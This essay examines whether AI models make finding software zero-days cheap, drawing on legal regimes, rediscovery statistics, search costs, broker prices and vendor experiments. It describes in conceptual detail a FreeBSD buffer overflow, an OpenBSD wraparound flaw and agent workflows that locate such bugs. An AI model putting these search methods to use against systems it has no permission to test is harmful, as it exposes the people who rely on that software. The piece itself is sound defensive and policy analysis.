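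Portugal has gone further with a decree-law of December 2025, in force since April 2026, that exempts researchers from punishment even when they had no permission, provided they meet certain conditions. They must act only to find vulnerabilities, report them immediately, avoid disrupting the system or copying data unnecessarily, and delete any data within ten days of the fix. They may not use phishing or overload a system with traffic. Sources differ on a condition that matters a lot to people who look for flaws for a living. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*, researchers may not seek economic advantage, whereas Woolslayer describes the condition as a ban on *improper* financial gain.

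Latvia consulted on a similar exemption in the summer of 2026, but *Policy Pulse* objects that the draft makes protection depend largely on what happens to the system, regardless of the researcher's intent. Under such a rule, the student could take every reasonable care and still lose protection because a library's old server crashed. Germany's justice ministry also proposed protections in a draft law in November 2024.

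### China's reporting rule

A Chinese regulation that took effect in September 2021 requires a product's maker to report a vulnerability to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. Finders generally may not publish details before a fix exists, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about a severe flaw in Log4j, a component widely used in business software. An Alibaba Cloud engineer had discovered the flaw and reported it to the foundation that maintains Log4j, which is normal practice.

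The rule gives Chinese researchers no reason to stop looking. But it means the state may learn of a flaw within days, while most users are still exposed, and critics fear that its intelligence services will use that information. Since September 2026 the EU has also required makers to report flaws to public authorities within 24 hours, but only flaws that attackers are already exploiting. If states collect flaws before anyone fixes them, the public catalogue lists fewer flaws than people have found. That would slightly support Hotz's position, because secrecy would explain some of the apparent scarcity of zero-days.

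### Selling and using exploits

The United States has no general ban on selling exploits. But a seller commits a crime by knowingly helping a buyer commit one, and export controls restrict some sales abroad. Peter Williams, a former manager at a US defence contractor, sold exploit components to a Russian broker and was charged with theft of trade secrets because the components belonged to his employer. He pleaded guilty in October 2025. British law is stricter and makes it a crime to supply a hacking tool believing that someone is likely to use it for an offence. Twenty-seven governments have signed a voluntary code on the trade in commercial hacking tools, drawn up under an initiative called the Pall Mall Process.

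A skilled searcher can therefore usually sell an exploit lawfully to a government or a broker, at least in the United States. Using the exploit on someone else's computer is generally illegal, and the law makes few exceptions, even for victims of hacking. *Cyber Policy Failure Congress Refuses to Address*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, gives the example of a hospital's security chief who watches thieves copy her files. She would commit a federal crime if she entered the next computer in the chain to interrupt the transfer.

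### Old flaws in open code

Open-source software makes it possible to check how much of the scarcity the law explains. Anyone may download OpenBSD or FFmpeg, read every line, attack a copy at home and publish the results without bypassing access controls or breaching a licence. Yet Mythos Preview found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years and another that had been in FFmpeg for 16. Schneier (2026), in *April 2026 Archives*, notes that thousands of developers working on key software had failed to find the flaws that the model found.

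Software that anyone may lawfully search still contains old flaws, so fear of the law cannot be the only reason that flaws go unfound. For these programs, it seems to explain little or nothing.

Hotz's defenders can reply that permission to read code does not make anyone read it. Volunteers do much of the work on open-source projects, and someone who could find a subtle memory error in FFmpeg could earn far more doing something else. This reply is stronger for FFmpeg than for OpenBSD, which has been closely examined. It also lets his defenders keep his conclusion only if they give up the legal half of his premise. If poor pay and lack of attention can leave a flaw in open code for 16 years, they could do the same in closed code.

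His remark about legalising hacking makes more sense as a claim that the law can discourage people from searching for flaws without forbidding it, by making what they find less valuable. If anyone could lawfully break into computers running OpenBSD, a flaw in OpenBSD would be worth money to whoever found it, and more people would surely look. That is probably right, but then the ban on using exploits is what holds them back, and lifting it would expose everyone who relies on the software. Criminals already ignore that ban, and most of them still don't find zero-days.

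The legal premise fits live services best, such as a bank's website, an email provider or the library's own booking page. Outsiders cannot get a copy of these systems, and the law can treat an honest search as a break-in unless the owner has invited them to test. Many flaws in these services may well be easy to find but remain undiscovered because honest people are afraid to look.

It only partly fits closed products. An American who buys a phone can usually study it lawfully, within the terms of the copyright exemption. The main legal risks come from the licence and from publishing what she finds. Working from compiled code is also slower than working from source code, regardless of the law.

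It does not fit open-source software, where Anthropic found its best-known examples, so legal reform would have done little to reveal those flaws sooner.

On live services the law also treats a person who uses a model much like a person who does the work by hand. In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted an order against the AI company Perplexity, whose browser agent shops on Amazon for its users. The court reasoned that when an agent acts on a user's instructions, the user is the one accessing the site. The ruling concerned shopping, and the court limited it to the CFAA and its Californian equivalent. But on the same reasoning, a researcher who points a model at a bank's website without permission is the one who breaks in. Researchers who obey the law therefore can't test the site without permission, while criminals can ignore the law and attack it with the same model.

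## How plentiful undiscovered vulnerabilities are, and what it costs to find one

Hotz starts from the claim that most software contains many undiscovered flaws. Suppose the library's booking program has only five. When the firm fixes the one the student reported, thieves lose a fifth of their ways in, and four more fixes would leave them with none. Researchers call such flaws sparse. If the program has 5,000 flaws, they are dense, and fixing one barely matters because a thief needs only one of the other 4,999.

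Eric Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005) that finding and patching flaws did little good in the long run. Earlier work that Rescorla cites gave some support for this, arguing that a defender has to work much harder than a determined attacker to prevent a single break-in, and that testing a large system soon brings diminishing returns once the obvious bugs are gone.

In the 2026 dispute, Hotz's argument depends on flaws being plentiful, while Anthropic's plan to give defenders a head start depends on them being scarce enough that fixing what Mythos Preview finds leaves noticeably fewer for the next model of the same quality. If flaws are very plentiful, a head start of a few months achieves little, since an attacker with a similar model will find different ones. Hotz's premise is therefore a better argument against Anthropic's plan than against its warning about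 the risk.

A program's size is a poor guide to how many vulnerabilities it contains. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), cites an estimate of 3 to 20 bugs per thousand lines of code, and ten to a hundred times fewer after thorough review. The newsletter AI Central (2026) puts FFmpeg at 1.5 million lines, which would mean 45 to 3,000 bugs even after thorough review. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities, and the range is wide enough to be consistent with vulnerabilities being either plentiful or scarce.

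### Counting by overlap

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The equivalent for software is rediscovery. If two people search the same program without talking to each other, the number of flaws they both find gives a rough estimate of how many there are:

total ≈ (one searcher's finds × the other's finds) ÷ finds in common

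Suppose the student finds 20 flaws in the booking program and a consultant finds 30, with six on both lists. The student found a fifth of the consultant's flaws. If the consultant's 30 are a fair sample of all the flaws, the student found about a fifth of the total, so there are about 100. Together they have found 44, which leaves about 56. With only one shared flaw the estimate would be 600, and with none the method would give no estimate, though we might suspect the total is large. Small overlaps also make the estimate unreliable. In this example, one more shared flaw would lower it from 100 to 86, and one fewer would raise it to 120.

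The weak point is the "fair sample" assumption. Some flaws are much easier to find than others, and searchers tend to find the same easy ones. Suppose the program has 1,000 flaws, but either searcher could find only the same 50. The student finds 20 of those 50, the consultant finds 30, and by chance about 12 are found by both. The formula then gives about 50 and misses the other 950. The overlap only helps estimate how many flaws are left for searchers like these two to find. Someone with a better tool may be able to find far more.

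The estimate can also be too high. If the student reads the code while the consultant runs a fuzzer, each will find flaws that the other's method misses, so their findings will overlap less and the estimated total will rise.

Most published studies report only a rediscovery rate, the share of one group's flaws that somebody else also found. A rate alone is hard to interpret. One would expect a rate of five per cent if the other searchers had found 500 out of 10,000 flaws, but also if they had found five out of 100. Ablon and Bogart acknowledge that their own low rate may mean that vulnerabilities are dense, or that they are very hard to find, or both.

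### The rates before AI

Ozment (2005) answered Rescorla by counting how often Microsoft credited more than one finder in its security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. The rate was just under 8 per cent. In a dissertation, Ozment also found that people were detecting vulnerabilities in OpenBSD at a decreasing rate, as one would expect if the supply were running out.

The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found had been in OpenBSD's code the whole time. So had a 37-year-old flaw that the Californian security firm Calif turned into an exploit in October 2026, according to its list of write-ups, *$ cat bugs.txt*. That flaw is older than OpenBSD itself, so it presumably came with code that the project inherited. Ozment had measured only the exhaustion of flaws that searchers could reach at the time, which is the weakness of the overlap method.

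Ablon and Bogart had much rarer data, records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, which they got from a group of exploit developers they call BUSBY. In March 2016, more than half of the underlying flaws were still unknown to the public. Exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after discovery, though a quarter lasted less than a year and a half and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

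Ablon and Bogart compared this stock with what outsiders had disclosed to get a collision rate, their term for rediscovery. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76 per cent of it. The figure was 0.87 per cent over a typical 90 days and 40 per cent over the whole 14 years. The Intercept (2017) highlighted their finding that flaws in widely available programs did not have shorter lives than others. Those flaws should have had shorter lives if popularity attracted enough searchers to use up the supply. But they warn that too few exploits in their data had died for such comparisons to be reliable.

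The same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a much higher rediscovery rate of 12.7 per cent among more than 2,600 reported vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity. They counted a flaw as rediscovered when two different parties had reported it before it became public. For instance, a hunter known as SkyLined reported a Chrome flaw on 3 February 2011, and David Westin of Microsoft reported the same one eleven days later. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome (195 of 1,798), 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android (77 of 352), but only two of 57 flaws in the encryption library OpenSSL were rediscovered. An earlier version of the paper had put the Chrome and Firefox rates about three percentage points higher, partly because Google's own testing system had filed some reports twice.

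Nobody gains much by reporting a flaw that has already been published, so the window for a second report is short. Herr and colleagues thus found a higher rediscovery rate than the RAND study, even though they usually measured it over less time. They attribute most of the gap to large differences in data and methods. BUSBY's researchers were looking for flaws to exploit in secret, and Ablon and Bogart suspect that such researchers look for different flaws, with different techniques, than people who report their finds. People who report flaws in Chrome often use fuzzers, and Google, which Herr and colleagues count as one of the parties finding flaws, also runs a huge fuzzing system on Chrome. Searchers using the same kind of tool on the same target will often find the same flaws.

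The RAND count also misses anyone who found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet. The blogger hboeck calls the 5.7 per cent figure impossible to know, since it would take a list of every zero-day that every actor had found. That is right if the figure is supposed to cover all rediscovery. It is more reliable as a measure of how often a secret flaw becomes public through someone else's work, which a government hoarding flaws would want to know first, but it comes from a single group.

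Both studies give some support to Hotz. In 2017 the owner of a secret exploit could expect it to last for years, so a lot of software contained flaws that only a few people knew about. Neither study can show whether there were many more that nobody knew about.

### Whether AI makes searchers collide

The rates from 2017 come from people who worked with different tools and habits. Language models could make searches more alike, because thousands of people now get the same new model in the same week and ask it much the same question. Anthropic spread its copies of Mythos Preview across different files to reduce this kind of overlap.

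In the summer of 2026, several teams found critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, within weeks of each other. Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July, at the request of the PHP Foundation. According to OKdiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026), which follows the companies' own timelines, Calif researcher Ryan Austin had several routes of attack on 1 August, and the firm reported the first flaw on 11 August. OpenAI researchers identified the same flaw that day, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found it on 19 August and reported it five days later. Almost every version of PHP released over more than a decade had at least one of the two flaws that the project later fixed.

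Accounts differ on what Wiz found. Tom's Hardware calls it an additional vulnerability, while OKdiario and The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, a summary of reporting by *WIRED*, report that Wiz independently found the same flaws. Calif and OpenAI were working in the same programme, so Wiz is the better example of an independent finder.

Three teams found a ten-year-old PHP flaw in three weeks, but this is a poor test of whether AI has greatly raised the rediscovery rate, because the weakness was already known. A user had reported in 2020 that certain inputs made PHP run out of memory, and auditors noticed the same behaviour in 2024, though nobody had shown that an attacker could use it. Anyone who read PHP's old bug reports would have had reason to look there. In ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, the consultant Daniel Card says that the model helped but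 "a human decided where to look", starting from a similar bug from 2004. Austin also credits knowledge of the history of PHP's flaws.

Two teams can also find an old flaw almost simultaneously without AI. Heartbleed had been in OpenSSL for years when Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it within days of each other in 2014. People remember such coincidences, but nobody keeps a list of the flaws that only one team found in a given month. Measuring how often separate teams find the same flaw would require a complete record of reports with the duplicates marked, like the one Herr and colleagues had, for the years since people began searching with models.

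The PHP flaws also show that it is hard to define what counts as a vulnerability. In 2024 the weakness was an ordinary bug, as far as anyone could tell, but in August 2026 it could be used to take over a server. Tom's Hardware notes that the flaws could be called effectively harmless until AI made them exploitable. The number of vulnerabilities in a program can therefore grow even if its code doesn't change.

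According to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on one of its decoy machines on 17 October, four days before the fix. Nobody knows how the attacker learned of them. It could have been another rediscovery, but a leak is at least as likely, because by then OpenAI had spent two months coordinating the repair with maintainers, security companies and government agencies.

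If AI does make it more likely that different people find the same flaw, keeping a flaw secret becomes more dangerous, and two months is a long time to take to repair one. Fixing flaws also becomes more worthwhile, because each fix is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker would also have found. Project Glasswing depends on attackers with similar models mostly finding flaws that defenders have already fixed, but it doesn't need software to be nearly free of flaws.

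There is also evidence against this. The 37-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Calif found came to light six months after Anthropic had run its model over the same system a thousand times. Two days after the PHP fix, the project warned of a third, related flaw that affected even the repaired versions. In May a single AI audit by Calif found 15 bugs in the FreeBSD kernel, the operating system's core, which Anthropic also examined. Jake Williams of the consultancy Hunter Strategy expects more long-lived bugs to surface, but told *WIRED* that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". He may well be right about any one generation of models, but the next generation will find harder bugs.

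### The cost of a search

Anthropic's OpenBSD search cost under $20,000 for a thousand runs, and the run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues point out that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody can know beforehand which run will succeed, so anyone who wants the flaw has to pay for the failed runs too.

If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the vulnerability, a thousand runs would succeed about 63 per cent of the time, and being 95 per cent sure of success would take about three thousand runs, or up to $60,000. The real odds could easily be several times better or worse, because this estimate rests on a single success. They also varied between runs, since each run started with a different file. Someone who already knew the right file might need to spend only about $50, so an experiment that gives a model the faulty code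 leaves out most of the cost.

In another way, $20,000 overstates the cost of a find, because the search also produced several dozen others, none of them as serious. If there were about forty in all, each cost roughly $500. A defender who intends to fix everything can reasonably use that figure. For an attacker who wanted control of OpenBSD machines, the $20,000 apparently bought nothing, because the worst flaw found only crashed them.

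Anthropic's search of FFmpeg cost about $10,000 over several hundred runs. It found the 16-year-old flaw, which Carlini and colleagues think would be hard to exploit, and several others they consider important. Two months later, according to AI Central, a security start-up called depthfirst ran an AI agent over all of FFmpeg and reported 21 previously unknown flaws, some dating from 2003, at a computing cost of about $1,000, or $48 per flaw.

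AI Central compares depthfirst's $1,000 with Anthropic's $10,000 as though Anthropic's money had bought only the 16-year-old flaw, but it bought more than that. How serious depthfirst's 21 flaws are compared with Anthropic's also matters as much as how many there were, and the $1,000 leaves out the cost of the people who built the agent. Still, a tenfold difference is large, and even if half of it comes from how the costs were counted, the price of searching a much-studied program fell quickly in the spring of 2026. FFmpeg would also be a good program to try the overlap formula on. Anthropic was still reporting many of its finds privately in April, so the maintainers may know how many of depthfirst's 21 they had already heard about.

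Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (July 2026) describes the cheapest case. (RCE stands for remote code execution, the ability to run one's own commands on someone else's machine.) One of the company's researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way to take over websites that run WordPress, the popular publishing software. The search cost about $25 and took about ten hours, with at most four agents. The researchers adapted a prompt that OpenAI had published for solving a mathematics problem, according to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*.

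Like Anthropic's $50, the $25 figure leaves out the cost of failed attempts, though here other people made them. Many researchers must have tried the new model on well-known programs that month, and those who found nothing had nothing to publish. If two hundred of them spent $25 each and one succeeded, the find cost $5,000 in total, which is still very cheap.

None of these figures includes the cost of checking the reports. By April Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 of them. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89 per cent of cases and were within one level in 98 per cent. Anthropic has not said what the reviews cost. If a professional charges $150 an hour and needs half a day for each report, checking one costs $600. That is more than the $500 spent on the model's average OpenBSD find and twelve times what depthfirst spent on an FFmpeg flaw. Checking three thousand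 reports would cost $1.8 million. Carlini and colleagues say that they may eventually have to relax the reviews, and the contractors' high rate of agreement with the model is the best argument for doing so.

An attacker doesn't need a second opinion on a flaw's severity or a clear report for the maintainers. The attack only has to work, and the model can often test that itself. Searching may therefore cost the attacker little more than the computing, while the defender pays to check the flaw and then to repair it.

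The price of the same work done by a person is harder to estimate. Twenty thousand dollars would pay a skilled researcher in a rich country for a month or two. Wiz claims that one researcher with AI did in a week what would have taken a large team months, but Wiz sells security tools and was describing its own success.

### What flaws sell for

At the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin in May 2026, researchers demonstrated 47 zero-days in up-to-date products to judges and won $1.29 million, according to AI Central. That is about $27,000 per zero-day, a little more than Anthropic spent on its whole OpenBSD search. Some entries chained several flaws together, so the average prize per successful attack was higher.

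Brokers' prices vary much more. Zerodium's old list ran from $5,000 to $1.5 million, and other sellers asked for more. *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (blkstone, 2017) reproduces a passage from the RAND study in which one firm put its prices at three to five times those on Zerodium's 2016 list. Apple pays its top reward, $2 million, for a complete attack on an iPhone, while a flaw in the library's booking program earns nothing.

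These prices are a poor guide to difficulty. The library flaw is worthless because nobody wants to buy it, and that would be true even if it had taken years to find. Ablon and Bogart concluded that labour accounts for only a minor part of an exploit's price, and that most of it reflects the exploit's value to the buyer and the lack of supply. In their data, turning a flaw into a working exploit took a median of 22 days, which even at $1,000 a day is only $22,000.

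A sceptic on Hotz's side could take this as confirmation that the work is easy and the high prices reflect something else, but would then have to explain the lack of supply. Ahmed's point about iPhones also applies, since easy work would have brought the price down. The price is for a finished attack, so it is some evidence that the whole job is hard, even if any single step might not be. "Easy" therefore describes finding a flaw in ordinary software much better than breaking into an updated phone.

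WordPress is a harder case for Hotz than phones are, because its code is open and the law was no obstacle to a search. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) reports that the flaw affected hundreds of millions of websites and that no comparable flaw had come to light in WordPress's core for almost a decade. If brokers really pay $500,000 for such a flaw, people also had a strong financial incentive to look, yet none surfaced until a new model found one for $25. Either it was very hard for people to find, or somebody had found one, sold it and kept quiet. The second explanation is possible, given the long lives of BUSBY's exploits. If it is correct, the publicly known flaws understate what skilled people can do.

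The $500,000 figure comes from the finder, and a published offer doesn't show that anyone paid that amount. Prices also probably lag behind costs, because brokers set them when finding such a flaw took a rare specialist. If models keep finding WordPress takeovers for the price of a meal, brokers will stop paying $500,000 for them. If that price fell while phone attacks stayed expensive, it would be a fairly direct sign of which kinds of software have become easy to find flaws in.

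The price of zero-days has protected some people from attackers who could not afford them. Ablon and Bogart wrote in 2017 that any serious attacker could always get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. A model that finds flaws cheaply therefore saves an intelligence agency some money but adds little that it could not already buy. A criminal who could never have raised $500,000 gains much more from a search that costs $25, or even $5,000.

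## Whether cheaper models find the same flaws

Withholding Mythos Preview could protect people only if the models already on sale could not do the same work. Within two days of the announcement, the security company AISLE published an experiment suggesting that many of them could, at least when it came to finding flaws. It used two flaws that Anthropic had described in detail, one in FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD. One is much harder to spot than the other, and a lot of the later argument about cheaper models depends on which flaw people have in mind.

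### An overflow and a wraparound

The FreeBSD flaw closely resembles the one in the library's booking program. FreeBSD can share files with other computers over a network. One function (a named block of code that does a single job) copies part of an incoming request into a fixed space with 96 bytes left. The only check on the length, in another part of the code, allows up to 400 bytes, so a request can spill as many as 304 bytes into the neighbouring memory. The flaw had been there for 17 years. Carlini and colleagues call it relatively straightforward, and say its age shows why a model should search even the files that people skip because "obviously someone would have checked that before".

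The OpenBSD flaw involves how the system keeps track of lost data. Computers number the data they send each other, and the receiver reports which stretches have arrived so that the sender can repeat only what got lost. When sending data, an OpenBSD machine keeps a list of the gaps. It deletes a gap when a report covers it, and adds one to the end of the list when a report reveals a new gap further along. One report should never make it delete the only gap and add another, because the report would have to start both before the old gap and after the last data acknowledged so far.

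But after about 4.3 billion the numbers start again at zero, like the hours on a clock, and to decide which of two numbers came first, OpenBSD in effect went the shorter way around. That works for numbers that are close together. Suppose the gap starts at twelve o'clock and the last acknowledged data is at one. Half past six is five and a half hours after one, so it counts as later than one, and five and a half hours before twelve, so it counts as earlier than twelve. A report that starts at half past six therefore passes both tests. OpenBSD deletes the only gap, tries to attach a new one to the now-empty list, and crashes. A stranger could send such a report because the code checked where the reported stretch ended but not where it started.

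Each piece of this code is reasonable by itself. The missing check usually does no harm, the comparison is right for every number an honest computer would send, and the list works as long as the two tests can't both succeed. A reviewer has to notice all three and then ask about a number that never comes up in normal use. Random testing doesn't help much either. Niels Provos, the security engineer who added this code to OpenBSD in November 1998, had a model sweep through the possible values after Anthropic's announcement, and he reports in *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* (2026) that only two of 4.3 billion triggered the flaw. In FreeBSD, by contrast, anyone who looks at the line that copies the data and asks whether the data will fit has more or less found the flaw.

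### AISLE's experiment

AISLE sells an AI system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities, so it had a commercial reason to show that nobody needs Anthropic's restricted model. Its founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, described the experiment in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026) and published the transcripts. Fort gave each model only the faulty function, explained what it does and which values come from the network, and asked the model in a single request to assess it for vulnerabilities. The models could not run anything or open other files.

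All eight models found the FreeBSD overflow. The smallest was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for).

Only GPT-OSS-120b, a larger open-weight model, recovered the whole chain of reasoning behind the OpenBSD flaw. It also proposed essentially the fix that OpenBSD had adopted. Kimi K2, also open-weight, got part of the chain. The other six fell short in different ways. For example, Gemma 4 traced the crash but not what made it possible, and DeepSeek R1 considered the wraparound but dismissed it. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, answered that the OpenBSD code was robust. Fort calls this pattern "jagged", meaning that no model is best at everything and that neither size nor price predicts which will do well.

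The prompts also contained hints, and Fort gives "consider wraparound behavior" as an example. That hint reveals the hardest step in finding the OpenBSD flaw, but most of the models still failed.

Fort acknowledges that the scores are an upper bound on how well the models would do in a search of their own, that he did not test the models with tools, and that the experiment does not show open models finding and weaponising the FreeBSD flaw from start to finish. He doesn't deny that Mythos is very capable, but he argues that a well-designed search would narrow the code down to small pieces anyway, so the system around the model matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, which gives it a commercial interest in this argument but doesn't make the argument wrong.

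Others cited the study with fewer reservations. In April, Bruce Schneier and David Lie wrote on Schneier on Security that AISLE had replicated "many of Anthropic's published anecdotes", and in May *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, on the same site, said the company had reproduced Anthropic's results. But Fort had tested whether models could recognize two flaws when given hints, and had built no exploits. One critic of the study, citing LinkedIn, has reported that Schneier advises AISLE. That claim rests on the critic's word, and the April essay mentions no connection.

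### Code that is already fixed

Soon after Fort published, a reader named Chase Brower wrote on X that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability when he gave it the repaired version of the FreeBSD function.

Fort called this a fair test and repeated it with seven models. Every model found the flaw in the faulty code on every run. On the repaired code, they wrongly reported a flaw in 13 of 19 runs, usually on the grounds that an attacker could get past the new check with a negative length. The program stores the length in a form that cannot be negative. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time on both versions. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported a flaw every time on both versions, so their answers could not be used to tell whether this function was faulty.

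The first experiment had measured only sensitivity, the share of real flaws that a search catches, while the second measured specificity, the share of sound code that it correctly labels as sound. Judging a model requires both figures, because it can reach perfect sensitivity by calling all code vulnerable, or perfect specificity by calling all code sound.

A model that correctly clears one piece of safe code may still wrongly flag another. Fort had also tested more than 25 models on a few lines of Java that look like a textbook flaw but are safe, because the program discards the user's input without using it. GPT-OSS-120b failed this test and its smaller sibling passed. Many large commercial models failed too, though Fort ran the original test in May 2025 and notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 now pass.

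Specificity matters so much because nearly all code is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw, and a model that reads them all catches nine of the ten. The number of false reports then depends on how often it raises an alarm over the 9,990 sound ones:

| Sound functions wrongly flagged | False reports | Real flaws reported | Share of reports that are real |
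|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 999 | 9 | 1 in 112 |
| 2% | 200 | 9 | 1 in 23 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | about half |

A model that clears 98 per cent of sound code still gets 22 of every 23 reports wrong. If each report takes half a day to check, one person would need about five months to check them all and would find nine flaws. A weaker model that caught only five of the ten flaws but flagged just one sound function in a thousand would produce about 15 reports, which the four-person library firm could check in a couple of weeks. The weaker model is therefore more useful to a firm that small.

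The 13 false alarms in 19 runs do not belong in the table, because a newly repaired function still looks a lot like a faulty one, and ordinary code has fewer features that would trigger a false alarm. The false-alarm rate over a whole operating system is probably much lower, but even a low rate can cause trouble.

### Whole files and single functions

AISLE's experiment also left out the search itself. In Semgrep's April essay, Isaac Evans recalled that after Heartbleed became public, many vendors hurried to announce that their tools could find it too. Recognising a flaw in the one function that contains it is much easier than discovering it among thousands of functions when nobody knows whether there is anything to find.

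Evans's company, Semgrep, tried to measure the difference. *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes showing five models, three from the large American labs and two open ones, the file that contained each flaw and asking them to find it, eight times each. A second round showed them only the faulty function. Even the first round was easier than real discovery, because someone had already picked the file and the prompt implied that it contained a flaw.

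In 80 attempts on whole files, no model fully explained either flaw. Three attempts, two by GPT-5.4 on FreeBSD and one by Qwen 3.6-plus on OpenBSD, named the right function as the main finding and partly explained the flaw. Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best publicly available model, reached the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight attempts, but only after blaming something else. It missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts.

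The models did much better when given a single function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD function and part of the mechanism in all eight attempts. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 gave a complete explanation once and two of the three necessary conditions in the other seven attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the flaw every time. DeepSeek R1 at one point described all the elements of the flaw but then concluded that the code was safe.

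Semgrep says that none of the models finds these flaws "without extremely revealing hints". That is fair for OpenBSD but too harsh for FreeBSD. No model got full marks on the FreeBSD function, but full marks required mentioning the 400-byte limit or the 304-byte overflow, and a model shown only the function could not see that limit because it is set in other code. Semgrep also has an interest here, since it sells a scanner that searches code by fixed rules and concluded that models work best when such a scanner first picks out the places to look.

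A third vendor got a different result with one of the same models. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes running Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 inside an open-source coding agent. The model first divided the file into chunks (42 for the FreeBSD file), then a separate copy examined each chunk and could open other files to check possible flaws. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, but GPT-5.4 never did.

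Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts when Semgrep gave it the whole file, but found it every time when Vidoc had it divide the file first. The model chose the divisions itself, so they didn't rely on anyone's knowledge of the flaw. This is better evidence than AISLE's own for Fort's view that the system matters a great deal. It also means that a model Anthropic was already selling could find the subtlest flaw the company had published, once someone pointed it at the right file.

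Vidoc's verdicts, however, cover only whether a model found the target flaw. Forty-two copies of a model, each told to look for flaws in its own chunk, might also have reported many that did not exist, which is the problem in the table above. The models did worse on other flaws that Anthropic had described. Neither fully reproduced the one in FFmpeg. In the closest run on wolfSSL, an encryption library, the model found where a check was missing but misunderstood what an attacker could do as a result. Both models did find a flaw in how another library, Botan, decides which certificates to trust.

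### Searching a whole operating system

AISLE then removed the hints and stopped choosing the file in advance. Fort's *System Over Model* presents a deliberately crude scanner that sends every file to a small model. In separate requests, the model describes what the file does and where outside data enters, looks for flaws, and then tries over several rounds to reject bad findings. The scanner does not run code or choose where to look next. By default it uses GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's range.

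Fort first tried the scanner on the file with the known FreeBSD flaw, running each of six models three times. They found the flaw in 13 of the 18 runs. On the repaired file, they wrongly reported it in only one of 18. Compared with the earlier experiment, the scanner missed the flaw somewhat more often but wrongly reported it far less often, which is the purpose of the rounds of rejection. However, the test on the repaired file counted only false reports of that one flaw, so a run that invented a different flaw elsewhere in the file would still have passed.

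Fort then ran the scanner over the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, for ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks. His team reviewed the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest, with help from coding assistants, and some were real. The FreeBSD developer responsible for the file server confirmed one, a fault in the same part of the system as Anthropic's flaw. The security team was still assessing another, a memory error about 26 years old, when Fort wrote. All the computing, including a scan of OpenBSD and the tests on known flaws, cost under $100.

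The model discovered these bugs without being told where they were. Still, Fort does not say how many of the 30 to 40 were false, and nobody had gone through the hundreds below them. The cheap model did the first pass, and people and stronger tools did the rest. Vidoc's more thorough method cost up to $30 a file, so applying it to all 35,000 files could cost about a million dollars. A cheaper method has to choose the files first, and a small model seems good enough for that.

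Fort did not test the scanner on the OpenBSD wraparound, and he expects it would miss most of the 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE's full system had earlier found in the encryption library OpenSSL. Very small models can find simple overflows, but Fort doesn't claim that they can find subtler flaws.

Provos got further with the subtler kind. He built a workflow in which one model directs others, keeps a journal of what they have tried, and has code run to confirm each suspected flaw. The first version, using Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet 4.6, identified his own 1998 mistake but could not demonstrate the crash. He then steered Opus 4.6 by hand until it did. He knew what he was looking for, so this was not discovery either. But later runs on other software needed much less help. GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, found an unreported flaw that had been in a widely used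 library for 18 years. In APNIC's *The day after the zero-days* (2026), he says he reproduced Anthropic's result with Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1, and calls finding vulnerabilities "an orchestration problem, not a frontier-model problem".

In his own tests, however, a smaller model could not run the workflow at all, and he used Opus 4.7 to work out how serious GLM's find was. The organisation of the work makes much of the difference, but only once the model is good enough. By the spring of 2026, some models that anyone could download were good enough.

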